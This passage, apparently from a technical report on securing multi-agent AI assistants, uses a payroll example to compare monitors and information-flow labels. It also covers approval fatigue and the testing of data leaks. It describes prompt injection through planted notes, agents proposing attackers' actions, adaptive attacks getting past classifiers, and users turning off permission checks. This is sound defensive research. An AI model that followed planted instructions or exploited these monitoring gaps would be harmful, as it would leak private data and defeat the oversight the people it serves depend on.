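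The remaining 20% is the code-review job, whose legitimate result is a comment that outsiders can read. That job is one in five, so the 20% depends on the benchmark's mix of jobs. DelegateGuard leaked nothing when all destinations were internal. In another 84 attacks on jobs with public destinations, it leaked 36 times, as the proposition predicts.

The output filter leaked nothing because it was given the exact secret to look for, which a real filter wouldn't have. It failed most normal tasks because they involved showing private data to someone allowed to see it.

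DelegateGuard refused all ten actions in a set of cases designed to show how it differs from the list, which allowed them all. In five cases, an agent tried to finish its work after the user had cancelled the task. In the other five, an agent tried to send the wrong data to a permitted sink. Both situations could arise in the payroll assistant, where a curious manager would want the salaries sent to a permitted mailbox.

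Most tests with real models used small ones. Under attack, Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44 of 45, and the monitor blocked every one. When Qwen2.5-7B ran whole conversations, 84.4% of attacked runs leaked without a monitor and 20% with one, again all in code review. After one refusal, the model tried the same forbidden address and was refused again. In a smaller check inside LangGraph, models of up to 72 billion parameters had leak rates of 11–20% and completed every normal task.

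The best current models would propose far fewer of these actions, so the benefit of a monitor would look smaller with them. But the monitor's decisions don't depend on the model, and each decision takes about one or two microseconds.

### Mistakes in the grant

A monitor enforces whatever grant it receives, even a mistaken one. Tran-Truong and colleagues kept the monitor the same and introduced mistakes into the grants. With the smallest sufficient grants, none of the 45 attacks succeeded. Adding a single outside web address for convenience let 30 of them succeed. The other 15 failed only because they involved a cancelled task.

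Most of the other mistakes either did no harm or stopped legitimate work. A missing operation or a purpose that didn't match blocked all 45 normal tasks, which staff would notice immediately. An extra label or an unused operation changed nothing. An extra sink is more dangerous because every normal task still works, so nobody has a reason to look for it.

In the payroll assistant, the extra sink might be the upload address of an outside payroll bureau, added in case someone needs it later. DelegateGuard's design requires a person or a company rule to confirm each new outside sink before it is added to a grant. The payroll office could also set an expiry date so that permission to use a temporary sink ends automatically.

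Grants often become too broad because someone loosens them after a legitimate action fails. AWS's gateway checks every tool call, including its values, and refuses by default. It also has a mode that records what a policy would have refused without blocking anything. The payroll office could run the monthly job in this mode to find the missing permissions and add only those. The test should use invented salaries, because this mode would not stop a leak.

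David C expects attackers to need several attempts, so the monitor's log of refused calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. The payroll office should see the reason for each refusal, but the agent needs to know only that the call failed. A detailed explanation would help an attacker who controls the agent choose the next attempt.

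## What usefulness is lost and how much can be recovered

A monitor that blocks everything outside a grant also blocks legitimate work that nobody thought to include. How much it blocks depends on where the assistant's messages normally go, so a designer can estimate the loss by sorting a typical week of requests by destination.

### A week of payroll requests

Suppose the payroll office sends the assistant 200 requests in a week. It answers 150 on screen, such as how many people joined in March. Another 30 end in an email to a manager on the office's address list. The last 20 end in an email to someone else, such as the pension provider, an outside payroll bureau or an employee at a private address. These numbers are invented, but a company can get its own from its mail software's records.

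| Set-up | Requests finished | Requests lost | Approvals | Where a tricked agent could email salaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted email | 200 | 0 | 0 | Any mailbox |
| No email | 150 | 50 | 0 | Nowhere |
| Email to listed managers only | 180 | 20 | 0 | A manager's mailbox, unless a template fixes the content |
| Email to listed managers, and to others with a person's approval | 200 | 0 | 20 | Any mailbox, if the person approves |

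When the assistant can't finish a request, the payroll officer can still copy the answer from the screen and send it by hand. At two minutes each, the 50 lost requests would take 100 minutes a week. Letting the assistant email only fixed recipients recovers 30 of them without anyone's approval and would cut the manual work to 40 minutes, so it should come first.

Having the officer approve the other 20 emails seems to recover them in little time, about ten minutes a week at half a minute each. But the safety of those emails then depends on whether the officer notices a bad one.

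### How well people check what they approve

Microsoft researchers warned in 2025 that approval prompts can cause fatigue and leave people open to manipulation, and measurements from 2026 support the warning. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Yet users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they do refuse some kinds of request.

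Anthropic also tested how often people catch a bad request. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a payroll officer. Anthropic published the result to support replacing prompts with an automated check.

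Other research suggests that people become less careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or deadlines more than trust in the agent.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't tell the user enough, for example because it showed a command but not what the command would do to their files. If the payroll office relies on approval, the officer shouldn't be able to turn it off.

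Letting people set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or sending information.

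The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than when people approved each action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. People in this group had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show which feature caused the difference. Still, a payroll rule of "ask before emailing an outsider" would leave the hard decision to a busy officer. The office can settle the clear cases in advance by always allowing the team totals to go to listed managers and never allowing the full salary list to leave.

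An automated reviewer may do better than a person. In Anthropic's test, Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would still have let 110 of the 1,053 commands through. In a separate test with attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 7% even after Anthropic had strengthened it. These results suggest putting an automated check before the officer's review. Neither the check nor the review is as dependable as a fixed recipient list, which blocks every unlisted address.

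### What a reviewer has to see

Suppose the payroll officer asks the assistant to send the pension provider only a headcount. A planted directory note makes the records agent add salaries to the attached file. The officer then sees a prompt to approve sending `report.csv` to the pension provider. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the officer can't tell from the prompt that the file contains salaries.

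*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts for cases like this with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. That gave 120 unsafe and 120 legitimate requests for each screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
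|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values in the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the last two screens differed by 7.9 percentage points in unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. With each of these screens, reviewers approved seven of 30 violations that depended on several linked steps.

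For the payroll officer, a screen built on the same principles would show:

- the officer's original request, word for word;
- the exact recipient, text and attachment that the mail software will send, taken from the software and not from the agent's description;
- one sentence on the result, such as "This file contains rows from the payroll table and would go to the pension provider";
- the recorded steps that support this sentence, with any gaps marked.

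The software should check again before sending, in case the message has changed since the officer approved it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) also recommends explaining what extra access a request would give and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. Here, the screen could offer to send the headcount without the attachment.

The sentence about the result is only as reliable as the monitor that produces it. Hossain and colleagues use a monitor that records which files the agent made from which data. In a separate test, it detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. When it blocked actions instead of just reporting them, one small model carried out unauthorised actions in 6 of 120 malicious runs, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate runs, down from 104. The payroll office could let such a monitor block clear violations and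 send only the uncertain cases to the officer.

Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about one unsafe request in four. If the officer did the same and judged each request independently, an attacker with four attempts would have about a 67% chance of getting at least one through. Real reviewers may do worse because they rarely see an attack, whereas half the requests in the study were unsafe. At the study's rate, the officer would also wrongly refuse about three of the 20 emails, so the "none lost" in the first table is optimistic.

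The company can check whether the officer is really reviewing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. It also recommends giving reviewers deliberately wrong proposals, which the software blocks before they take effect. If the officer approves these, the agent is in practice working without supervision.

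### Restricting an agent only after it reads private data

Many emails to outsiders contain nothing private. Suppose 12 of the 20 are requests for forms or dates that need no payroll data. With labels, the agent can email outsiders until it reads private data, after which the software blocks messages to anyone not entitled to that data. The 12 emails can go out without approval, which leaves eight for the officer.

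Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses labels in this way:

1. Software around each tool attaches two labels to every result. One records whether an outsider could have written it, and the other records who may read it.
2. The agent's context takes on the combined restrictions of everything in it. Text based on several documents is open only to people who may read them all.
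3. If a new result would make the context more restricted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
4. The model can pass the variable to a tool, have an isolated model answer a question about it, or open it. Opening it adds its restrictions to the context.
5. Before each tool call that could do harm, the software checks the labels against a policy. For example, the policy might allow an email only if every recipient may read its contents.

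CaMeL commits to a plan before it reads any data, whereas a FIDES agent can choose its next step after seeing a result. But opening private or untrusted data limits what the FIDES agent may do afterwards.

Like CaMeL's tags, the labels can miss what someone could infer from the agent's choice of actions, for example when it sends an email only if somebody's salary passes a threshold.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o. With FIDES but no policy checks, 21 succeeded. With the checks on, the benchmark's scoring counted three successes, but the researchers examined them and concluded that none were real violations. The table shows how many ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

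| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks. Adding only label checks reduced this to 42%, while FIDES completed 50%. Some of the remaining loss was intentional, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file that an outsider could have written. Some occurred because the model confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

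Both models are old, and current ones may handle variables better. Costa and colleagues hid results in variables only when an outsider could have written them, not when they were merely private. Their test therefore didn't measure how much work a payroll agent could complete if it had to keep salaries out of its context.

### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this kind of comparison is unfair to labels. Several of them also worked on FIDES. They point out that agents in real products usually ask for permission before a consequential action, but benchmarks credit an unprotected agent with finishing a task however many approvals it would have needed. They propose measuring the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most $k$ approvals:

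$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals each}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

For the payroll week, if the officer approves every legitimate request, this gives:

| Set-up | No approvals ($k = 0$) | At most one per task ($k = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every email | 75% | 100% |
| Fixed recipients, approval for the other 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Fixed recipients and labels, approval for the remaining 8 | 96% | 100% |

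On AgentDojo, basic label checks reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion. Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that tells the model which policy applies to each tool so it can plan around the restrictions. Without any approvals, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES, and it cut total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. These counts come from runs without attacks and assume a person would approve every legitimate action, so they measure convenience, not how well people catch attacks.

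Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can mark the email as trustworthy once instead of approving ten tool calls. This reduces fatigue but makes a mistake more harmful. A payroll officer who marked a planted directory note as trustworthy would accept the attacker's instructions for the rest of the task.

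### Deciding when private data may leave

Even the monthly totals must be declassified before the mail software can send them. Designers can have a fixed program, a person or another model make that decision, or they can rely on a narrow answer format.

The payroll office's program is the safest choice because it always releases the same kind of value to the same people. FIDES's design also allows a policy to treat short, fixed-format answers more leniently than free text. For example, a policy might release a limited number of yes-or-no answers about private data but block a written summary. Costa and colleagues didn't include restricted formats in their AgentDojo test, so the results don't show how well these formats work.

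Whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation, so Kolluri and colleagues have a person approve each message rather than letting users lower the secrecy of a whole piece of data. That suits the eight payroll emails that contain private data, because a pension provider, for example, may be entitled to one employee's salary but not to the rest of the payroll table.

In FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, ordinary software intercepts anything an agent tries to write or share after it has read protected records. If the recipient isn't already approved, a separate model compares the message with those records and answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". This model doesn't receive the agent's conversation, so an outsider can't use that conversation to mislead it. Unlike a monitor that uses only labels and destinations, it checks the message's content.

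The researchers tested FlowSeal against outsiders who made ordinary-looking requests without planting instructions. In one attack, the outsider gave the agent a list of true and false private facts and asked it to delete the false ones. The remaining entries were the true ones, so the agent revealed private facts without writing any. This attack extracted 75.6% of the private items from an agent that had only strict privacy instructions, and 2.3% from an agent with FlowSeal. When the outsider disguised the request as work on a shared document, the rates were 52.2% and 0.5%.

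FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless general-help tasks that required no private data, compared with 75.9% for the best of five prompt-based defences and 25.1–60.7% for the other four. In a separate test, the owner of the data was willing to approve its release if asked. FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the private items, while the prompt-based defences in that test delivered 61.0–85.6%, partly because FlowSeal's agent asked for consent less often. At FlowSeal's delivery rate, about five of the eight payroll emails that legitimately contain private data would not arrive as intended.

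FlowSeal's usefulness also depends heavily on the checking model. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that always blocked unknown recipients, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. With a rule that always allowed them, 24.9% of private items leaked in the shared-document attack. The study leaves prompt injection to other defences, so its leak rates don't show how the checker would handle text an attacker wrote to mislead it.

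### How restrictions spread between agents

Labels also make the assistant less useful over time through label creep. If the payroll officer keeps one conversation open all day and the assistant looks up a salary at nine in the morning, every later email from that conversation to an outsider needs approval, even if it contains nothing private. Starting a new session for each request avoids this, but the assistant then forgets what it was working on. Notes shared between sessions bring the problem back if they carry the old labels.

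The arrangement of the agents affects how far labels spread. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, a November 2026 study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measured this in a simulation without a language model. The researchers generated 1,000 random tasks, each with 20 tool calls that could depend on one another, divided the calls among five agents, and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent was labeled sensitive for the rest of the task once it made a sensitive call or received text from an agent with that label.

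They measured the share of tool calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it. A system might block such calls, so they used this share as a stand-in for lost usefulness. They then compared each arrangement with an ideal one, in which agents had direct links wherever one needed another's output and no other links. With four sensitive calls, the extra loss was:

| Arrangement | Loss above the ideal |
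|---|---|
| Every agent linked to every other | About 0 points |
| Ring | About 3 points |
| Hierarchy with managers | About 4 points |
| Star, with a central orchestrator | About 5 points |

An orchestrator spreads labels because it relays text between all the agents. After it relays a salary from the records agent, even a harmless request it sends to the mail agent carries the payroll label. If the agents communicate directly, the mail agent receives text from an agent that has seen the salary only when the task requires it.

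Grouping the sensitive tools in a few agents reduced the loss in every arrangement, because fewer agents received the label. Even the ideal arrangement did not eliminate the loss, since some tasks need private data early and other tools later. The actual loss could differ from these figures, because a policy may still allow many of the calls made under a sensitive label.

For the payroll office, the simulation supports keeping the payroll query and the program runner with the records agent, and sending totals straight from the program that computes them to the mail software. The orchestrator then never handles a salary. This fits the advice to cut unnecessary links, because the ideal arrangement used far fewer connections and did as well as linking every agent.

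Labels can also be wrong about what influenced a message. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) notes that tracking only the path between tools raises an alarm whenever an agent writes a report after reading a web page, even if the report uses nothing from the page. Such tracking can also miss text that changes which tool the agent uses, and it loses track of data between sessions unless the memory keeps the labels. In 400 test scenarios, a baseline modelled on FIDES scored 0.522 on a scale that combines missed flows and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The paper's own tool scored 0.928. However, Cai and colleagues designed the benchmark around these weaknesses, and their tool examines records after a run, so it can help explain a leak but can't prevent one.

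### What restricted product modes give up

Vendors don't know which tasks each customer can do without, so some offer a restricted mode that customers can choose. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting for people and organisations that handle sensitive data. It limits the connections that an attacker could use to get data out:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, which may be out of date |
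| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code made in the Canvas editor | No network access |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, although users can still upload files |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or write actions that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps in managed workspaces | Administrators decide |

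The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* concluded that in this mode ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful. The mode doesn't stop planted instructions from reaching the model, so they can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that data can't get out, because connected apps and unforeseen combinations of features may still let it out.

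Some critical work depends on apps, so administrators can keep chosen ones in Lockdown Mode, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. OpenAI advises them to allow an action that writes data only if they are confident that nobody untrusted can see the result. Administrators therefore still have to work out, for each app, where untrusted people could see the data it writes.

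Users can also turn the mode off for a single chat. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a payroll officer who handled salaries in both products would have this protection in only one.

Coding tools have a similar trade-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running the agent in an isolated environment as safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability. Turning off all permission prompts takes no effort but is unsafe in most situations. Auto mode falls between the two. Its classifier is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user with a good reason to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

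### Over-restricted agents and excluded tasks

The Sophos practitioner writing in SC Media argues that companies have seen trial projects fail because they restricted agents too much for them to be useful. The article gives no figures, but Claude Code's usage data shows how people react to constant interruptions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Most of them had allowed either every command or a general programming language, which is nearly as permissive. The payroll software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks altogether.

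The opposing argument is that the excluded tasks are the dangerous ones, and the SC Media article partly concedes this. The abilities people most want from an agent are largely the ones that make up the lethal trifecta. In the payroll week, the 20 excluded requests are the only ones that send email to an address the office hasn't checked. Counting them as a 10% loss of usefulness treats them like any other task, although they account for most of the risk from email.

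Both arguments can be right because how much usefulness a restriction removes depends on how easily a person can do the work instead. A programmer whose agent runs hundreds of commands a day can't reasonably run them all by hand, so strict approval prompts lead to blanket permissions. The payroll officer can send 20 emails by hand in 40 minutes, and has good reason to accept that delay if a mistake could expose everyone's salary.

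The office can also reduce the loss by finding excluded requests that recur. Suppose five of the eight weekly emails with private data go to the same payroll bureau, each with the same few fields. The office can add the bureau's mailbox to the list with its own template and grant, and an ordinary program can fill in the fields. The office should add such addresses sparingly, because an unneeded address let attacks through in DelegateGuard's tests. The other three emails are unusual, and the officer might as well write them without the assistant.

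## Testing that the separation holds

The redesigned payroll assistant has address lists, grants, separate notes and a monitor. A reviewer has to check whether the running system matches the design and whether staff can still do their work with it.

### Recomputing reach from live permissions

Testing starts with the configuration because checking it doesn't require an attack. If the records agent still has a route to an outside address, the design has failed, even if no model has used that route yet.

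1. Export each agent's tools, credentials, open network destinations, links to other agents and shared stores from the running software.
2. Recompute every agent's effective reach from this export, without looking at the design document.
3. Compare the two. For each difference, decide whether the system or the document is wrong, and correct it.
4. From each agent's own environment, attempt one forbidden action of every kind and confirm that it fails.

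The fourth step catches tools that do more than their descriptions state. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a September 2026 review by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, calls this implementation drift.

The reviewer also has to check that the logs would record a leak. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that the existing agent logs researchers replayed through a monitor rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Without timestamps, the reviewer can't tell whether an email went out before or after the payroll officer cancelled the job. A simple test is to send a harmless message to every sink and see whether the search finds each one.

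### Planting marker records

A marker is an invented item that exists only in the private data, so finding it anywhere else proves that the data moved. The reviewer should plant markers in a copy of the assistant that uses fictitious staff records, which keeps real salaries out of the test.

AgentLeak, by El Yagoubi and colleagues, uses three kinds of marker: unique strings, realistic fake values and facts written as ordinary sentences. *ContextLeak* (2025), which audits leaks from the examples developers give a model, also uses false statements that no model would produce by itself. The payroll copy could contain a random reference code, a salary of 61,847 that nobody else earns, and a note that one employee is on leave to build a boat.

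Searching for exact matches is not enough to find leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested detection methods on 1,000 labelled pieces of text, and exact search found 8% of the leaks. Adding patterns for known formats, such as card numbers, raised this to 18%, and adding a language model as a judge raised it to 93%. The full method also flagged 4.8% of the clean pieces, so a person has to check what it flags.

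Markers should look relevant to the task. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) found that agents wrongly passed on information more often when it seemed useful for the task than when it was clearly unrelated, so a plausible salary is a harder test than a random code. The reviewer can also add lookalike records, such as a "Team 7B" beside Team 7. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used such decoys and found that agents tended to pick a sensible tool but apply it to the wrong record.

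Each private store should have its own markers, with new ones for each run. A marker found in an email then shows which store and run it came from. Without markers, this is hard to work out afterwards. In one set of failure logs from multi-agent systems, the best of three methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases.

### Running attacked and ordinary tasks in pairs

The effect of an attack is hard to judge without an ordinary run for comparison. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection. Each pair shares a user task and expected answer. The payroll reviewer can run the same month-end job twice, with and without a planted directory note. If a total is wrong both times, the note didn't cause the error.

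Before starting, the reviewer writes down the definition of a leak, which is any marker, reworded or not, that appears in an observable sink. Each run begins from the same saved state. Afterwards, the reviewer searches every sink in the inventory, including outgoing network traffic, image requests, the staff directory and the contractor's log. Searching only mailboxes would have missed the OMNI-LEAK attacks that copied data into a public table.

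Evidence that the separation holds should come from records that the agents can't see or edit, not from an agent's own statement that it sent nothing. Liu and colleagues keep their scoring rules hidden from the agents and log every tool call, resource access and message separately.

Some planted text takes effect only in a later session, so the reviewer also has to plant text, end the session, start an ordinary task and search again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 328 such cases in *HarnessSafe*, covering memory, shared files and delegation to other agents. As a check, they removed one necessary part of the attack at a time, which cut the success rate from 25.8% to at most 2.5%.

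They never count an unfinished run as safe. A crashed agent leaks nothing, so counting its runs would make an unreliable assistant look secure.

They also record how far each attack got, because designs with nearly the same attack success rate can stop attacks at very different points. Suppose the records agent ignores the planted note in one design, while in another it obeys the note and the monitor blocks the email. Neither design leaks the salaries, but in the second a single mistake in the monitor's policy would release them.

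### Leak rate, task completion and false blocks

The reviewer needs three measures:

- *Leak rate* is the share of attacked runs, leaving out crashes, in which a marker reached an observable sink.
- *Task completion* is the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant finished correctly.
- *False blocks* are legitimate actions that the system refused, as a share of all legitimate actions the agents attempted.

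As an invented example, suppose the reviewer tests three versions of the assistant on 100 attacked tasks and 100 ordinary tasks, and each ordinary task takes three tool calls.

| Version | Leak rate | Task completion | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 20 of 100 (20%) | 97 of 100 (97%) | 0 of 300 (0%) |
| Everything blocked | 0 of 100 (0%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
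| Restricted assistant | 0 of 100 (0%) | 91 of 100 (91%) | 6 of 300 (2%) |

The version that blocks everything ties for first place if tests measure only leak rate. Surapani and colleagues warn about this and note that studies almost always leave out false blocks, which they call false denials. They want researchers to measure security and usefulness on the same tasks and report both.

The last row also shows why the reviewer needs the third measure. The restricted assistant failed nine tasks, but false blocks caused only six of them. The other three match the original assistant's failures, so loosening the grants probably wouldn't fix them. A false-block rate of 2% per action stopped 6% of tasks because each task needs several actions.

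Repeating each ordinary task gives a better idea of its reliability. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for several agents, estimates the chance that an agent succeeds $k$ times in a row. If a task succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials, the estimate is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A payroll task that succeeds in nine of ten trials has an estimated 70% chance of succeeding three times in a row, since $\binom{9}{3} / \binom{10}{3} = 84/120$.

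Surapani and colleagues also call for measuring how many approvals users have to give, how much delay the checks add, how much effort policies take to write, how complete the audit trail is, and how well the system resists attackers who adapt. The payroll reviewer could report approvals per week, seconds added per email, and whether someone can trace each email back to the officer's request using the logs alone.

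One test scenario covers cancellation. A user lets an agent query a database for an hour but cancels after 45 minutes. Queries before the cancellation should succeed, a query at minute 50 should fail, and the tester has to check what happens to a query in progress when the user cancels. In the payroll version, the officer cancels after half the emails have gone out.

Their pre-deployment checklist also covers whether tools that are each permitted could together reveal more than the task requires. The redesigned payroll email has this problem. If Team 7 gains one member in April and nothing else changes, its manager can subtract March's total from April's to get the new person's salary. Every email is permitted, and none contains a marker. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) includes test cases in which several harmless items together reveal a protected fact, and the payroll reviewer should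 add a similar case for consecutive totals. Surapani and colleagues found no existing mechanism that limits this kind of leak according to what the task requires, so the payroll office has to decide whether to accept it.

### What 300 attempts without a leak can show

Suppose the restricted assistant gets through 300 independent attacks without a leak. If the true leak rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

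$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

A quick approximation for any number of leak-free attempts $n$ is $3/n$.

Whether a 1% leak rate is acceptable depends on how often the assistant reads an attacker's text. With 100 exposed queries a day, it means one leak a day on average. For the monthly payroll job, the same rate gives about an 11% chance of a leak in a year. To show that an assistant with 100 exposed queries a day leaks no more than once a year, a reviewer would need about 110,000 attempts without a leak.

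The calculation also assumes that the search finds every leak. If it finds a share $s$ of them, the bound becomes about $1\%/s$. El Yagoubi and colleagues' full method found 93%, which barely changes the bound, but exact matching found only 8%, which raises it to about 12%. Exact matching would probably do better on attacks that copy whole rows, but the reviewer can't assume that every attack does.

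If one of the 300 attempts leaks data, the upper bound on the leak rate rises to about 1.6%, but finding and closing the route is more useful. The count then restarts from zero, because the earlier attempts tested a different system.

### Attackers who adapt

The formula treats attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed. At 1% per attempt, an attacker would have about a 60% chance of at least one success within 90 attempts, according to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). But a real attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to work.

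Chen and colleagues measured the difference on 1,024 browsing tasks. They first tried injections as they had found them, mostly on live websites, then let an automated attacker revise each one after every failure, with up to 64 attempts per task. The last column below shows what 64 independent attempts at the original success rate would have achieved.

| Agent | Original attack | After adapting | Predicted if attempts were independent |
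|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 32% |

The prediction is far too low for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2, against which the attacker improved with feedback. It is too high for Sonnet 5, probably because some tasks are better protected than others and repeated attempts on those rarely help. A reviewer therefore can't use a low success rate for fixed attacks to predict how an agent will do against a persistent attacker.

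Attacks that had to change something in an application are closer to sending a payroll email, and they succeeded less often than attacks that only had to alter the answer. They still succeeded on 7.90% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 28.52% against GPT-5.5. Neither is its maker's strongest model, so a payroll office using a stronger one should expect lower success rates.

The reviewer can avoid much of this uncertainty by replacing the model with a script that always follows the attacker's instructions. The script requests every forbidden action: salaries to the contractor, salaries to a permitted manager, a blind copy, a write to the shared notes. If the monitor refuses them all, better attack text can't get the same requests through. One trial per rule is then more informative than 300 attacks on a real model. Scripts can't cover routes that the reviewer hasn't thought of, or private data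 hidden in content that the rules permit. The reviewer should focus attacks on the real model on those cases and let the attacker adapt.

### Published test suites

The original AgentDojo tests one agent at a time. In June 2026 Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that followed an agent through a database, tools, memory and messages to other agents in a single workflow with a stated privacy policy. A system could pass a separate test of each and still leak a value that went from the database into memory and then to another agent. Several suites now cover parts of that path:

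| Suite | Several agents | Shared state | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 210 tasks | Yes, and the same tasks with one agent | Shared files and records | Planted text in some tasks |
| Gupta and colleagues, 265 scenarios | Yes, in two arrangements | Private, shared and mixed memory | None; accidental leaks only |
| Zhang and colleagues, 328 cases | 30 cases of delegation | 72 cases on memory, 6 on shared files | Planted text that acts later |
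| *Judging Before Propagation* | Yes | 12 private and 18 shared items per case | A compromised agent |

Gupta and colleagues' suite suits the payroll office's everyday work best, because it labels each fact by whether the task needs it and by who may see it. Zhang and colleagues' suite is closer to the attack through shared notes, but it has only six cases on shared files. None of the suites contains the office's own tools, address list or grants. The office can use them to compare models and toolkits before buying, and as templates for its own test cases.

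### When to test again

A test result applies only to the configuration that the reviewer tested.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool, or a new version of one | It writes to a sink that nobody listed | Inventory, reach, scripted calls to its sinks |
| A wider permission | Normal work continues, so nobody notices the extra route | Reach, scripted forbidden actions |
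| A new shared store | It reconnects agents that the design separated | Reach, attacks that act in a later session |
| A changed model | It follows planted text more often, or finishes fewer tasks | All paired runs with the real model |
| A new agent | It adds tools, links and a new reader of untrusted text | Everything |

Changing the software around a model can affect security as much as changing the model. Zhang and colleagues scored combinations of model and software from 0 to 100 by how early they stopped attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.4 in Claude Code and 62.3 in OpenAI's Codex. In Claude Code, different models scored between 22.7 and 58.7. An update to the software around the model should therefore trigger the same tests as a new model.

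Adding agents can also make permission violations more common. Liu and colleagues score how well agents keep to their permissions, with 1 meaning no violations. Moving from one agent to several lowered the score for tool use from 0.91 to 0.64 and for access to files and records from 0.85 to 0.63. The models are several generations old, but systems built on newer ones would also have the extra links and permissions.

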